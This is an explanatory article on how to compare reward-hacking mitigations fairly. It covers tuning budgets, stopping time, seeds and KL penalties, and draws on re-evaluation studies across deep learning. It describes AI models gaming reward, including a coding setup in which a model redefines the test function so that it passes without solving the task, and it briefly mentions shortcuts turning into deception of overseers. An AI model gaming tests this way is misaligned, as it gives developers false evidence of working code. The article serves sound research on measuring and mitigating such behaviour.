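# Fair Baseline Comparison for Methods Claimed to Reduce Reward Hacking

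## What a claim to reduce reward hacking compares

Reward hacking is behavior in which an AI model earns high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the intended task. A mitigation is any change to training, reward or environment that developers make to reduce it. To show that a mitigation works, researchers usually train one model with it and one without it, then count how often each one hacks. The counts depend on the mitigation, but also on how long each run lasted, how large its training steps were, how many settings the researchers tried and what they looked at when choosing among them. The comparison is fair if those other factors could not have produced the difference in counts by themselves.

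### Training a model on a reward

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and writes by sampling from them. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities so that high-scoring answers become more common. Lambert (2025) lays out the loop in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model samples answers to a batch of prompts, a reward function gives each answer a number, and an optimizer adjusts the model so that the better-scoring answers become more likely. Then the updated model answers the next batch, and the loop goes on for thousands of batches or more. In its simplest form the update is

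$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), $J$ for the average reward, and $\nabla_\theta J$ for the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises that average fastest. The factor $\alpha$ is the learning rate, the size of the step that each training update takes.

The scores come from two main sources. For open-ended conversation, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. For mathematics and code, a program called a verifier or grader checks the final answer or runs a set of tests. Researchers call this second method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

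Neither a reward model nor a test suite measures exactly what developers want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective, which is unobserved, from the proxy that training optimizes in its place. The proxy reward is the reward model's score or the test suite's result. The true reward is the quality developers want, which experimenters measure with a stand-in that training does not optimize, such as human ratings or a second set of tests.

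### How the proxy and the true reward come apart

Answer length is the standard example for learned reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions, using a reward model built from human preferences. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the reward rose. To measure how much of the rise came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained. Few of the new answers were as short as the old ones, so that figure is based on a small overlap in length, but only 15% remained in a second run with a stronger restraint on the model. On two other datasets, 27% and 53% of the gain remained.

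It is harder to tell whether the longer answers were better. A panel of simulated judges preferred them to the starting model's answers 58% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length, the resulting model won almost as often, 56% of the time. They also warn that the simulated judges may favor length.

The difference between proxy reward and correctness is clearer with a coding grader. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces an environment in which the model can overwrite the tests that evaluate its program. Suppose the grader loads the model's code and then calls a function that runs the tests. If the model's code defines a function with the same name that checks nothing, the grader calls that function instead and records a pass. The model then receives the maximum proxy reward even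 if its program doesn't solve the problem.

This kind of hacking often grows during training. Wang and colleagues describe how a high proxy reward tends to go with real quality early on, but under stronger optimization the model moves toward unusual answers on which the proxy is unreliable. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model improves on the proxy even for new prompts, but the proxy is the wrong objective.

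### KL divergence and the penalized objective

Developers often restrain training by penalizing distance from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a trained model's output distribution $P$ and a starting distribution $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence equals zero when the two distributions are identical. If the starting model answers a question "yes" half the time and the trained model answers "yes" 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 using natural logarithms. If the trained model answers "yes" 99% of the time, it is about 0.64. The divergence isn't strictly a distance, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes its value.

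The penalized objective subtracts this quantity from the proxy reward:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\tilde r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\tilde r$ the proxy reward, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, usually the model that training started from. The second term is the KL penalty. The smaller its coefficient $\beta$, the further the model can move from the reference model to increase the proxy reward. Summing over all possible answers is infeasible, so the software estimates the divergence from the sampled ones. In the version in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty for each token is $\beta$ times the difference between the token's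 log-probability under the trained model and under the reference model. Lambert notes that many developers who train on verifiable rewards turn the penalty off.

The penalized objective has a known exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\tilde r(x,y)/\beta}$, in which two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, spell this out for a grader that only passes or fails. If the starting model produced one hack for every nine correct answers among those that pass on some prompt, the exact solution does too. Real training moves in finite steps, with one set of parameters for all prompts and often little or no penalty, so it generally reaches a different policy, which depends in part on the settings of the run.

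### A reward model in place of people

To observe overoptimization, an experimenter has to measure the true reward repeatedly during training. This is very expensive with human raters, because the differences are often small and each measurement takes many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost with a synthetic setup in which a fixed gold reward model replaces the human raters.

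They used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model. They had it score pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, which gave them 100,000 synthetic comparisons in place of human judgments. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. Then they trained a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model along the way, without using the gold scores in training. The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing, and they fitted a formula to the gold score's curve. The later paper *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also presents the setup as a way to study overoptimization without costly human feedback.

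Using a gold reward model in place of human raters makes the test less realistic. Human raters sometimes choose an answer that only appears to do what they want, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this error. They also warn that reward models correlate with one another, so a proxy may agree with a gold model in ways it would not agree with people. A gain in gold score is therefore good evidence about the synthetic task but weaker evidence about human users.

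### The vocabulary of a training run

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at some step of training. Early stopping means ending a run, or choosing an earlier checkpoint, before the final planned step. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the prompts and the sampling of answers; runs that differ only in seed show how noisy training is. The baseline is the method, with its settings, against which researchers compare a mitigation. (In reinforcement learning the same word also means an average that the algorithm subtracts from the reward to steady its updates. That sense plays no part here.)

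Researchers normally try several runs of a method, but their paper may report only the best one. The method's tuning budget is the number of trial runs, or the amount of compute, they use to find good settings for it. The selection signal is the measurement they use to pick settings and checkpoints. The tuning budget can be large. For a new starting model, Lambert recommends trying ten learning rates across a wide range, then searching more finely around the best of them, then running several seeds for the best few settings.

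### The claim and its rivals

With these terms the claim takes an exact form. Method $M$, with settings $s$, after $t$ training steps, hacks less than baseline $B$ with settings $s'$ after $t'$ steps:

$$H(M, s, t) < H(B, s', t')$$

$H$ is the amount of hacking, averaged over seeds. A paper's title typically mentions $M$ and perhaps $B$, but the inequality depends on six things, and changing any of them can reverse it.

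A claim about $H$ is meaningful only alongside a measurement of the true reward, because a model that has learned very little will often hack very little. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses three quantities: correctness, the probability that an answer is right; acceptance, the probability that the grader passes it; and the hacked share, the fraction of passed answers that are wrong. It defines reward hacking as acceptance rising while correctness falls. Suppose that out of 100 answers, the baseline model gives 60 right ones and 20 successful hacks, while the model trained with $M$ gives 24 and 8. Hacks drop from 20 to 8, but the hacked share stays at 25% and the second model solves far fewer problems.

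A false claim that a method reduces reward hacking matters for safety because developers who trust an ineffective mitigation may keep training stronger models on flawed rewards. Wang and colleagues review evidence that learned shortcuts can develop into deception and gaming of oversight.

Suppose, then, that an experiment finds the inequality to hold. The mitigation may be the reason. There are also rival explanations:

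- The model learned more slowly under $M$ and had not yet reached the stage at which the baseline model hacked.
- The researchers stopped $M$ at a better point in its training.
- $M$ received more tuning than $B$.
- The researchers chose $M$'s settings with information that they did not use for $B$, such as the true reward.
- The seeds were lucky.

An experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates how large some of these effects can be. They trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that accepted the correct product and also one particular wrong answer, the same for every problem. They measured the hack fraction, which is the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over problems. Training raised it by 0.03 on average with a learning rate of 0.001, and by 0.60 with a learning rate of 0.003. The method, the task and the number of steps were the same,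 so a mitigation that only made the model take smaller effective steps could have appeared very effective here.

The seeds mattered nearly as much. At the lower learning rate, ten runs that differed only in seed ended with hack fractions from 0.02 to 0.56. Their mean, 0.16, was above the starting model's 0.13, but their median, 0.11, was below it, so it is unclear whether training increased hacking at that setting. If $M$ and $B$ were identical methods, a comparison using one seed of each could still have shown a 28-fold difference. This is a toy model with about 100,000 parameters, and I wouldn't assume the effects are the same size in large models.

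Their choice of the lower learning rate also illustrates the selection signal. They chose the smallest rate whose final verifier reward was within 0.001 of the best, a rule that doesn't require access to the correct answers. If they had chosen one method's settings by this rule and a rival's by true accuracy, the rival would have had an advantage that no developer has when the true reward is hidden.

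A KL penalty may have much the same effect as stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's coefficient, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the other training settings. If it holds, a penalized run can beat an unpenalized one that trained too long, but an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalized run would give the same gain.

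All these factors can also work against $M$. An effective mitigation may show no advantage if researchers run it with a badly chosen learning rate or a single unlucky seed, and they may then drop it.

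## Published gains that shrank when baselines were tuned

A mitigation may outperform a baseline because researchers put more effort into tuning the mitigation. Researchers in several other areas of deep learning have tested this explanation by properly tuning the older methods in published comparisons and rerunning the experiments. In most cases the older methods caught up or nearly did. None of these studies measured reward hacking, so they are evidence about how researchers run comparisons, not about any particular mitigation.

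### Language models and image generators

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three network designs that were current before today's language models: the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which was the standard older design; the recurrent highway network (RHN), a newer rival; and NAS, a design produced by an automated search. An automatic tuner looked for the best learning rate, dropout rates (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training) and a few other settings for each one. Tuning one of the LSTMs took about 1,500 trials.

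The score is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 60 corresponds to an even guess among 60 words, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, the results were:

| Design | Earlier published perplexity (parameters) | Perplexity after retuning (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
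| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest of the three designs, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues estimated from repeated runs that a gap of 1.0 is statistically robust, and the LSTM leads both rivals by more than that. All three designs improved, but the RHN improved least, probably because its inventors had already tuned it well. Some of the improvement came from changes to how Melis and colleagues built the networks, not from the tuner.

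Their second dataset, Wikitext-2, isolates the effect of tuning better. Earlier work on Wikitext-2 had mostly reused settings from the Penn Treebank. A one-layer LSTM with settings reused this way had a perplexity of 76.3. An LSTM with the same depth and number of parameters reached 65.9 after a search on Wikitext-2 itself. This 10.4-point improvement is twice the largest gap between the three designs in the published Penn Treebank results.

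In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues studied how the ranking of methods depends on the tuning budget. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. By 2017 there were many variants, which differed mainly in the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes). Lucic and colleagues compared seven of them on four image datasets, with nearly the same architecture throughout. For each variant and dataset, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, then trained the best one 50 more times with different seeds. They scored the images by Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better.

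They resampled from the 100 trials to estimate the best FID a researcher could expect from any smaller number of trials. Given more trials, a variant that looked bad could beat one that looked good. With a small budget, they could not establish any statistically significant ranking.

"Are GANs Created Equal?" concluded that nearly all the GAN variants it tested can reach similar scores with enough tuning, but their scores still differed after the full hyperparameter search. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the mean FID (lower is better) ranged from 30.0 for the best variant to 65.6 for the worst. No variant was best on every dataset. The best variant on CelebA was the worst GAN on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it scored 20.3 against 6.7 for the leader.

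### Weak baselines copied from paper to paper

In both of those cases, other researchers could have improved the baseline by retuning it. In some fields, they hadn't run it at all. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that a search can find them. Many later papers reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss, two classic methods that date from 2006.

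Some of the low baseline numbers seem to go back to a single 2016 paper. The contrastive loss learns from pairs of images, and a batch of 32 images contains 496 possible pairs. The 2016 implementation used half as many pairs as images, or 16 for a batch of that size. It also set the triplet loss's margin, a required gap between distances, to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later authors cited the resulting numbers instead of implementing the losses themselves. Other differences between papers added to the apparent progress. For example, one widely cited 2017 paper used a pretrained network that was 7.6 percentage points more accurate than its competitors' on a dataset of bird photographs before any metric learning.

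Musgrave and colleagues gave each of 14 methods the same network and 50 rounds of automated search on validation data, then trained each method ten times with its best settings. On the bird photographs, the contrastive loss from 2006 found a correct nearest match 68.1% of the time, the highest of all 14. On a dataset of cars, it scored 81.8%, and the best newer method scored 85.5%. Methods had improved somewhat since 2006, but far less than the published improvements implied.

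Gains also shrank in recommender systems, which suggest films, products or articles to users. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers that proposed neural networks for this task at leading conferences. They could reproduce the results of only seven. They compared those seven with simple baselines, such as recommending what similar users liked, and tried 35 settings for each baseline. In six of the seven cases, a simple method often beat the neural network. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone worked best. It placed the right item among its top five suggestions for 54% of users, compared with 42% for the neural network.

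Neural collaborative filtering, one of the seven methods, had become a standard baseline for later papers. It clearly beat the simplest methods on a well-known film dataset, but a tuned linear model did slightly better. On another dataset, two of the simple methods beat it. Improving on such a baseline shows progress only relative to a weak reference point. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger follow-up, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural approaches.

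### What papers report about baseline tuning

Readers usually can't tell from a paper how much tuning each method received, and re-running the experiments takes a lot of time and compute. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa, 2024) examined 56 papers on predicting where a program contains bugs, all from leading software engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022. Of these papers, 73% discussed tuning for their own method, but 78% gave no information about tuning for the baselines. Ninety-four percent did not state the range of settings searched for the baselines, and none reported the baselines' best settings.

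Mukhtar and colleagues audited only the documentation and retrained nothing, so they point out that they cannot know whether the baselines were tuned properly. But tuning several neural baselines on several datasets can take days or weeks, and it would be odd to do that much work and never mention it. They suggest that some authors tuned their own model extensively and the baselines much less. Even for their own methods, only 14 of the 56 papers gave a search range and only four gave the best settings.

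These cases have a common cause, which a small calculation makes precise. Suppose researchers try $k$ settings for a method $A$ and keep the best, and let $S(A, k)$ be the score they can expect. If they try $k_M$ settings for the new method and $k_B$ for the baseline, the gain they report is

$$S(M,k_M)-S(B,k_B)=\big[S(M,k_M)-S(B,k_M)\big]+\big[S(B,k_M)-S(B,k_B)\big]$$

The first bracket is the new method's advantage at equal effort. The second is how much the baseline would have improved with as many trials as the new method, and it doesn't depend on the new method's quality. If $k_M$ is larger than $k_B$, the second bracket is normally positive, so two equally good methods will appear to differ. The same problem is more severe when the baseline has borrowed settings or a faulty implementation.

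The equation assumes that researchers choose settings by the score they report. With reward hacking they often can't, because the true reward is hidden. If they choose by proxy reward, a longer search may find baseline settings that hack more. Unequal tuning can then either overstate or understate a method's gain.

Comparisons can also be unequal in ways other than the number of trials. In adversarial training, the standard method with early stopping matched the gains of newer algorithms, and variants of LoRA (an efficient way to fine-tune large models) perform about equally well once the learning rate is tuned for each. Results in reinforcement learning also vary a great deal between random seeds.

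### Direct alignment algorithms in one search space

The most relevant recent case is direct alignment algorithms, which adapt language models to human preferences by training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), was published in 2023. Researchers have since proposed many alternatives and reported that theirs work better. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of these methods after tuning all of them over the same kinds of settings.

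DPO minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\, r(x,y_w)-\beta\, r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The score $r$ is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the trained model and under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ corresponds to the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

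Two of the other methods, ORPO and ASFT, had no such $\beta$. They also combined supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and preference training into one stage, while DPO keeps them separate. Comparing their published versions with DPO therefore compares training procedures as well as loss functions. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave both methods a separate supervised stage and a $\beta$.

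Adding a separate supervised stage to ORPO, which originally had a single stage, raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. In this benchmark, a language model judges answers against those of a reference system. Tuning $\beta$ helped further, raising ASFT's win rate on a Reddit summarization task by 43.4 percentage points. Comparing untuned ASFT with tuned DPO on that task would have made ASFT look like a far worse method.

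For the main comparison, the team tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for every method, or at least 24 combinations each. On the summarization task, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and ASFT had 87.2%. DPO was in the middle with 91.2%, and the model before preference training had 35.6%. The methods were also statistically similar on general instructions with a 3-billion-parameter model.

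Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, once tuned, all the methods perform similarly to DPO or worse. That is slightly too strong for some of their results. With an 8-billion-parameter model on ArenaHard, a harder benchmark, SimPO and ORPO won 21.5% and 20.9% of comparisons, and DPO won 19.0%. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way and overlap, so SimPO and ORPO may have a small advantage over DPO, but these results don't establish one.

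One difference did survive the tuning. The loss shown above is pairwise, because it depends only on the gap between the two scores. A pointwise loss treats each answer separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{point}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\, r(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\, r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Adding the same number to both scores leaves the pairwise loss unchanged but changes the pointwise loss. On ArenaHard with the 8-billion-parameter model, the four pairwise methods won between 19.0% and 21.5% of comparisons, and the four pointwise methods won between 13.5% and 17.3%. A permutation test compared the difference between the groups with the differences under all 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four. It gave $p = 0.014$, or one in 70, which is the smallest value the test can produce. The p-value was the same on every metric at this model size, but the results for the 3-billion-parameter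 model were mixed.

When the team averaged the results from each method's three best combinations of settings for the larger model, every pairwise method still beat every pointwise method on AlpacaEval 2, so the gap does not depend on one lucky combination. Mistral 7B, a model from another family, showed the same gap. The team proposes that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to move all the scores for a prompt up or down together, which does nothing to improve the ranking of answers. Their small controlled experiments support this explanation, but it is still a hypothesis. The tests cover only training on a fixed set of preference pairs, so the pairwise advantage may not carry over to methods that collect new answers during training.

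### Reasoning models and the starting model as baseline

In reasoning research, the baseline is often the model before reinforcement learning. It needs no further training, but the comparison can still be unfair because the baseline's score depends on how researchers prompt it, sample its answers and check them. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated published models under common conditions. They chose sampling settings separately for each model and repeated the short tests ten times with different seeds. These seeds affect only how answers are sampled from a finished model, so the spread in scores doesn't include randomness from training.

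Much of the evidence for progress came from very small tests. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. Changing the sampling temperature (how randomly the model picks each word) moved scores by up to 15 points on some tests, and running the same evaluation on a different computing cluster moved them by up to 8 points.

Several teams used reinforcement learning to further train the same model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In the new measurements, this starting model solved 28.7% of AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but their three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, which is not a significant improvement. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, scored 37.0%. On AIME 2025, it scored 30.3%, compared with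 22.3% for the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues judge DeepScaleR's gains to be robust.

The choice of baseline also mattered. Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that had not learned to follow instructions, raised its score on the MATH500 test from 64.3% to as much as 79.4%, a large and statistically clear gain. Qwen's developers had also released an instruction-tuned version of the same model, which scored 82.9%. The gain shows that reinforcement learning changed the base model, but a developer choosing between the two finished models for this test would take the instruction-tuned one.

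Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found weak baselines in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, some of which reported gains from random rewards or from a single training example. Most of the seven reported scores for the starting model well below the official ones. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the correctly evaluated starting model. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer checking could have produced the same apparent improvement without any training.

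### Gains that survive, and re-evaluations that under-tune

Some gains in these studies remained under a fair comparison, including DeepScaleR's improvement and the pairwise advantage. Among the seven reproducible recommender papers, one method, Mult-VAE, beat the best simple baseline by 10% to 20%. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned a stronger linear model for comparison, Mult-VAE still found more of the relevant items but was no better at ranking them.

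Researchers also tend to re-examine a field when they already suspect a problem, so the share of gains that disappeared in these studies probably overstates the share across deep learning.

A re-evaluation can also be unfair to the new method. Musgrave and colleagues fixed the batch size at 32 for every method in their main experiments, and FastAP, one of the newer methods, did badly. When they raised the batch size to 256, it performed on par with the rest, so the shared setting had made it look weak. Melis and colleagues had a similar problem with their third dataset, where they trained for about a tenth as long as the RHN's inventors had. Their best RHN did not match the published one, so their near tie between the RHN and the LSTM on that dataset is weak evidence about which is better after full training.

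The recommender study ran a new search for the baselines' settings but kept the published settings for most of the neural networks. The team defended this choice by saying that the data, code and evaluation were the same as in the original papers. That is reasonable, since the original authors had a strong incentive to find good settings. But a similar search might still have improved some of the neural methods, and the team left that test for later work.

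### Why baselines stay under-tuned

Unequal tuning can happen without dishonesty. The inventors of a method run it hundreds of times during development and learn which settings matter and what a failed run looks like. Melis and colleagues consider this extra tuning nearly unavoidable. The same people may run the baseline only at the end, when they need a number for comparison, and may not know that it needs a smaller learning rate or a larger batch.

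Errors in a baseline also get less attention than errors in a new method. When a new method scores badly, researchers look for a bug or try other settings. They have no obvious reason to investigate a bad baseline score, because it is the result they hoped for. A faulty baseline can therefore reach publication even when researchers are careful about everything they check.

Publication incentives also discourage researchers from improving baselines. Improving a baseline takes computing time and makes the new method look less impressive, and a strong enough baseline may leave nothing to publish. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues observe that the research community often accepts a new method once it beats some existing ones on one or two datasets. Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper takes less work than running the baseline, and it looks neutral because somebody else produced the number.

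A mitigation for reward hacking looks more effective when the baseline hacks a lot. A team whose unmodified model exploits the grader in most of its answers has a convincing demonstration of the problem and a good test for its mitigation. It has little reason to check whether a lower learning rate or a shorter run alone would have prevented most of the hacking.

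## Stopping time: less hacking or less training

Reward hacking tends to grow during training, so a method that only slows learning can look like a mitigation. In synthetic experiments, Gao and colleagues fitted formulas relating the gold score to how far optimization has gone, which show how large this effect can be.

### A slower learner on the same curve

Gao and colleagues optimized against their proxy reward models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the model's parameters alone: the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the software keeps the answer with the highest proxy reward. They measured progress by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

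$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that depend on the method and the proxy. They are unrelated to the learning rate and the penalty coefficient, which are often written with the same letters. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score rises and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$.

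The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then accurately predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried. That formula probably fails near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

To find the peak of the reinforcement learning curve, set its derivative to zero:

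$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The second derivative, $-\beta/d$, is negative, so this is a maximum. At the peak, $\alpha - \beta \log d^*$ equals $\beta$, so the height is $\beta d^*$.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. The gold score then peaks at 1.79, when $d = 4.48$. A baseline run that continues to $d = 10$ ends with a score of 0.79. A second method learns half as fast and is otherwise identical. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. When the baseline is at $d = 10$, the slower method is at $d = 5$ and scores 1.78. This is more than twice the baseline's final score, but the slower method is on the same curve and would also score 0.79 after twice as many steps.

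The result depends entirely on when the experiment ends. If the baseline takes 1,000 steps to reach $d = 10$, the two methods compare as follows:

| Steps | Baseline's $d$ | Baseline's gold score | Slower method's $d$ | Slower method's gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 4.48 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 609 | 6.09 | 1.69 | 3.05 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 0.79 | 5.00 | 1.78 |

The slower method looks worse before step 609 and better afterward. A real improvement would change the curve. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.40 to 0.35, for example, raises the peak from 1.79 to 2.24.

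The same problem arises when researchers measure when hacking begins. *SimHack* (2026) predicts this onset time for a planned training run, using data from 33 training recipes. It found that the onset depends on the recipe, chance, and the model's initial tendency to hack. Interventions guided by these predictions, such as changing the order of prompts, delayed the onset by 96.6% and improved task performance. Slower learning could also produce both results. Halving the speed of learning would delay every event in a run by 100%, and in the example above it also improves the final score. Changing the prompts may well do more than slow training down, and comparing the runs at their peaks would help to separate the two explanations.

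### Does a KL penalty do more than stop training early?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty's effect on the gold score was "akin to early stopping." At the same KL divergence, penalized models earned more proxy reward than unpenalized models, with no measurable gain in gold score. This widened the gap between the two scores, and the team left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

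*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) takes this as a sign that it may not matter much whether developers penalize KL divergence or stop training once the divergence reaches a threshold. It adds that the penalized models' higher proxy reward implies they learn a different policy. Two models with the same gold score on the original prompts could then behave differently on new kinds of prompts.

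Gao and colleagues warn that the result may also depend on the other training settings. They mostly used default settings, and they varied the penalty for only one size of model and one size of reward model. Their "unpenalized" runs were also already restrained, because their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far each update moves the model from its own recent version. This limit made the KL divergence from the starting model grow much more slowly and, for reasons they did not know, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

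A later experiment, by contrast, suggests that a KL penalty does more than stop training early. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on general instructions and used early stopping in every run, based on the win rate during training. Adding a KL penalty still raised the win rate against reference answers from 12.8% to 16.9% for the smallest model, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the middle one and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the largest.

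There are at least two possible reasons for the disagreement. First, Ackermann and colleagues used an algorithm that makes only one update per batch and so lacks PPO's built-in restraint, which means an explicit penalty can make more difference. Second, they searched for the best penalty strength for each model size. A run without a penalty has no strength to search over, so they may have compared the best of several penalized runs with a single unpenalized run. It is unclear how much of the gain this explains.

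The same team also found a method that does better than the KL penalty at equal KL divergence. In a synthetic setup with a gold reward model, they periodically reset the penalty's reference model to the current model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this gave higher gold scores than every penalty coefficient they tried. In theory, the optimum after $i$ resets is the same as under one penalty whose coefficient is $i$ times smaller, so a weaker penalty should have done as well if all that mattered were how far the penalty let the model move. The resets need many more training steps, so the method's advantage is at equal KL divergence, not at an equal number of training steps.

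*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter model. The stopped model had a higher win rate than one trained with a KL penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) started from the best checkpoint of an unpenalized run, after which further training makes the model worse, and continued training with penalties of various strengths. It reports a trade-off and says a very strong penalty acts uniformly on all deviations from that checkpoint, which would include useful ones.

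These results are compatible, because stopping at a good moment can work better than a KL penalty and still benefit from adding one. A mitigation should therefore have to beat a baseline that has both. The penalty also has to work as described. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that a common implementation, which differentiates an estimate of the KL divergence as part of the loss, usually gives the wrong gradient. A baseline described as having a KL penalty may therefore be less constrained than its coefficient suggests.

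### The precedent in adversarial training

Researchers studying adversarial training have already mistaken the effect of stopping time for progress. Image classifiers can make errors when a picture's pixels are changed very slightly. Adversarial training reduces these errors by training the classifier on altered pictures. The standard way to find damaging alterations is projected gradient descent (PGD), a series of small steps that each increase the classifier's loss. Researchers usually measure success by robust error, the percentage of altered test pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

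Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked this error through training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With PGD training, it fell to 43.2% soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on the training photographs kept falling.

TRADES, a newer method from 2019, had a published robust error of 43.4%, and researchers typically saw it as a substantial improvement over PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that this result relied on an early checkpoint. When they ran the TRADES code to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. The early TRADES checkpoint beats a finished PGD run by about 8 points, but a finished TRADES run beats it by less than 1 point. Rice and colleagues' best PGD checkpoint, with the same network and attack as in the TRADES paper, had an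 error of 42.3%, slightly better than the published TRADES result. They conclude that early stopping alone can match the gains of almost all recent algorithms.

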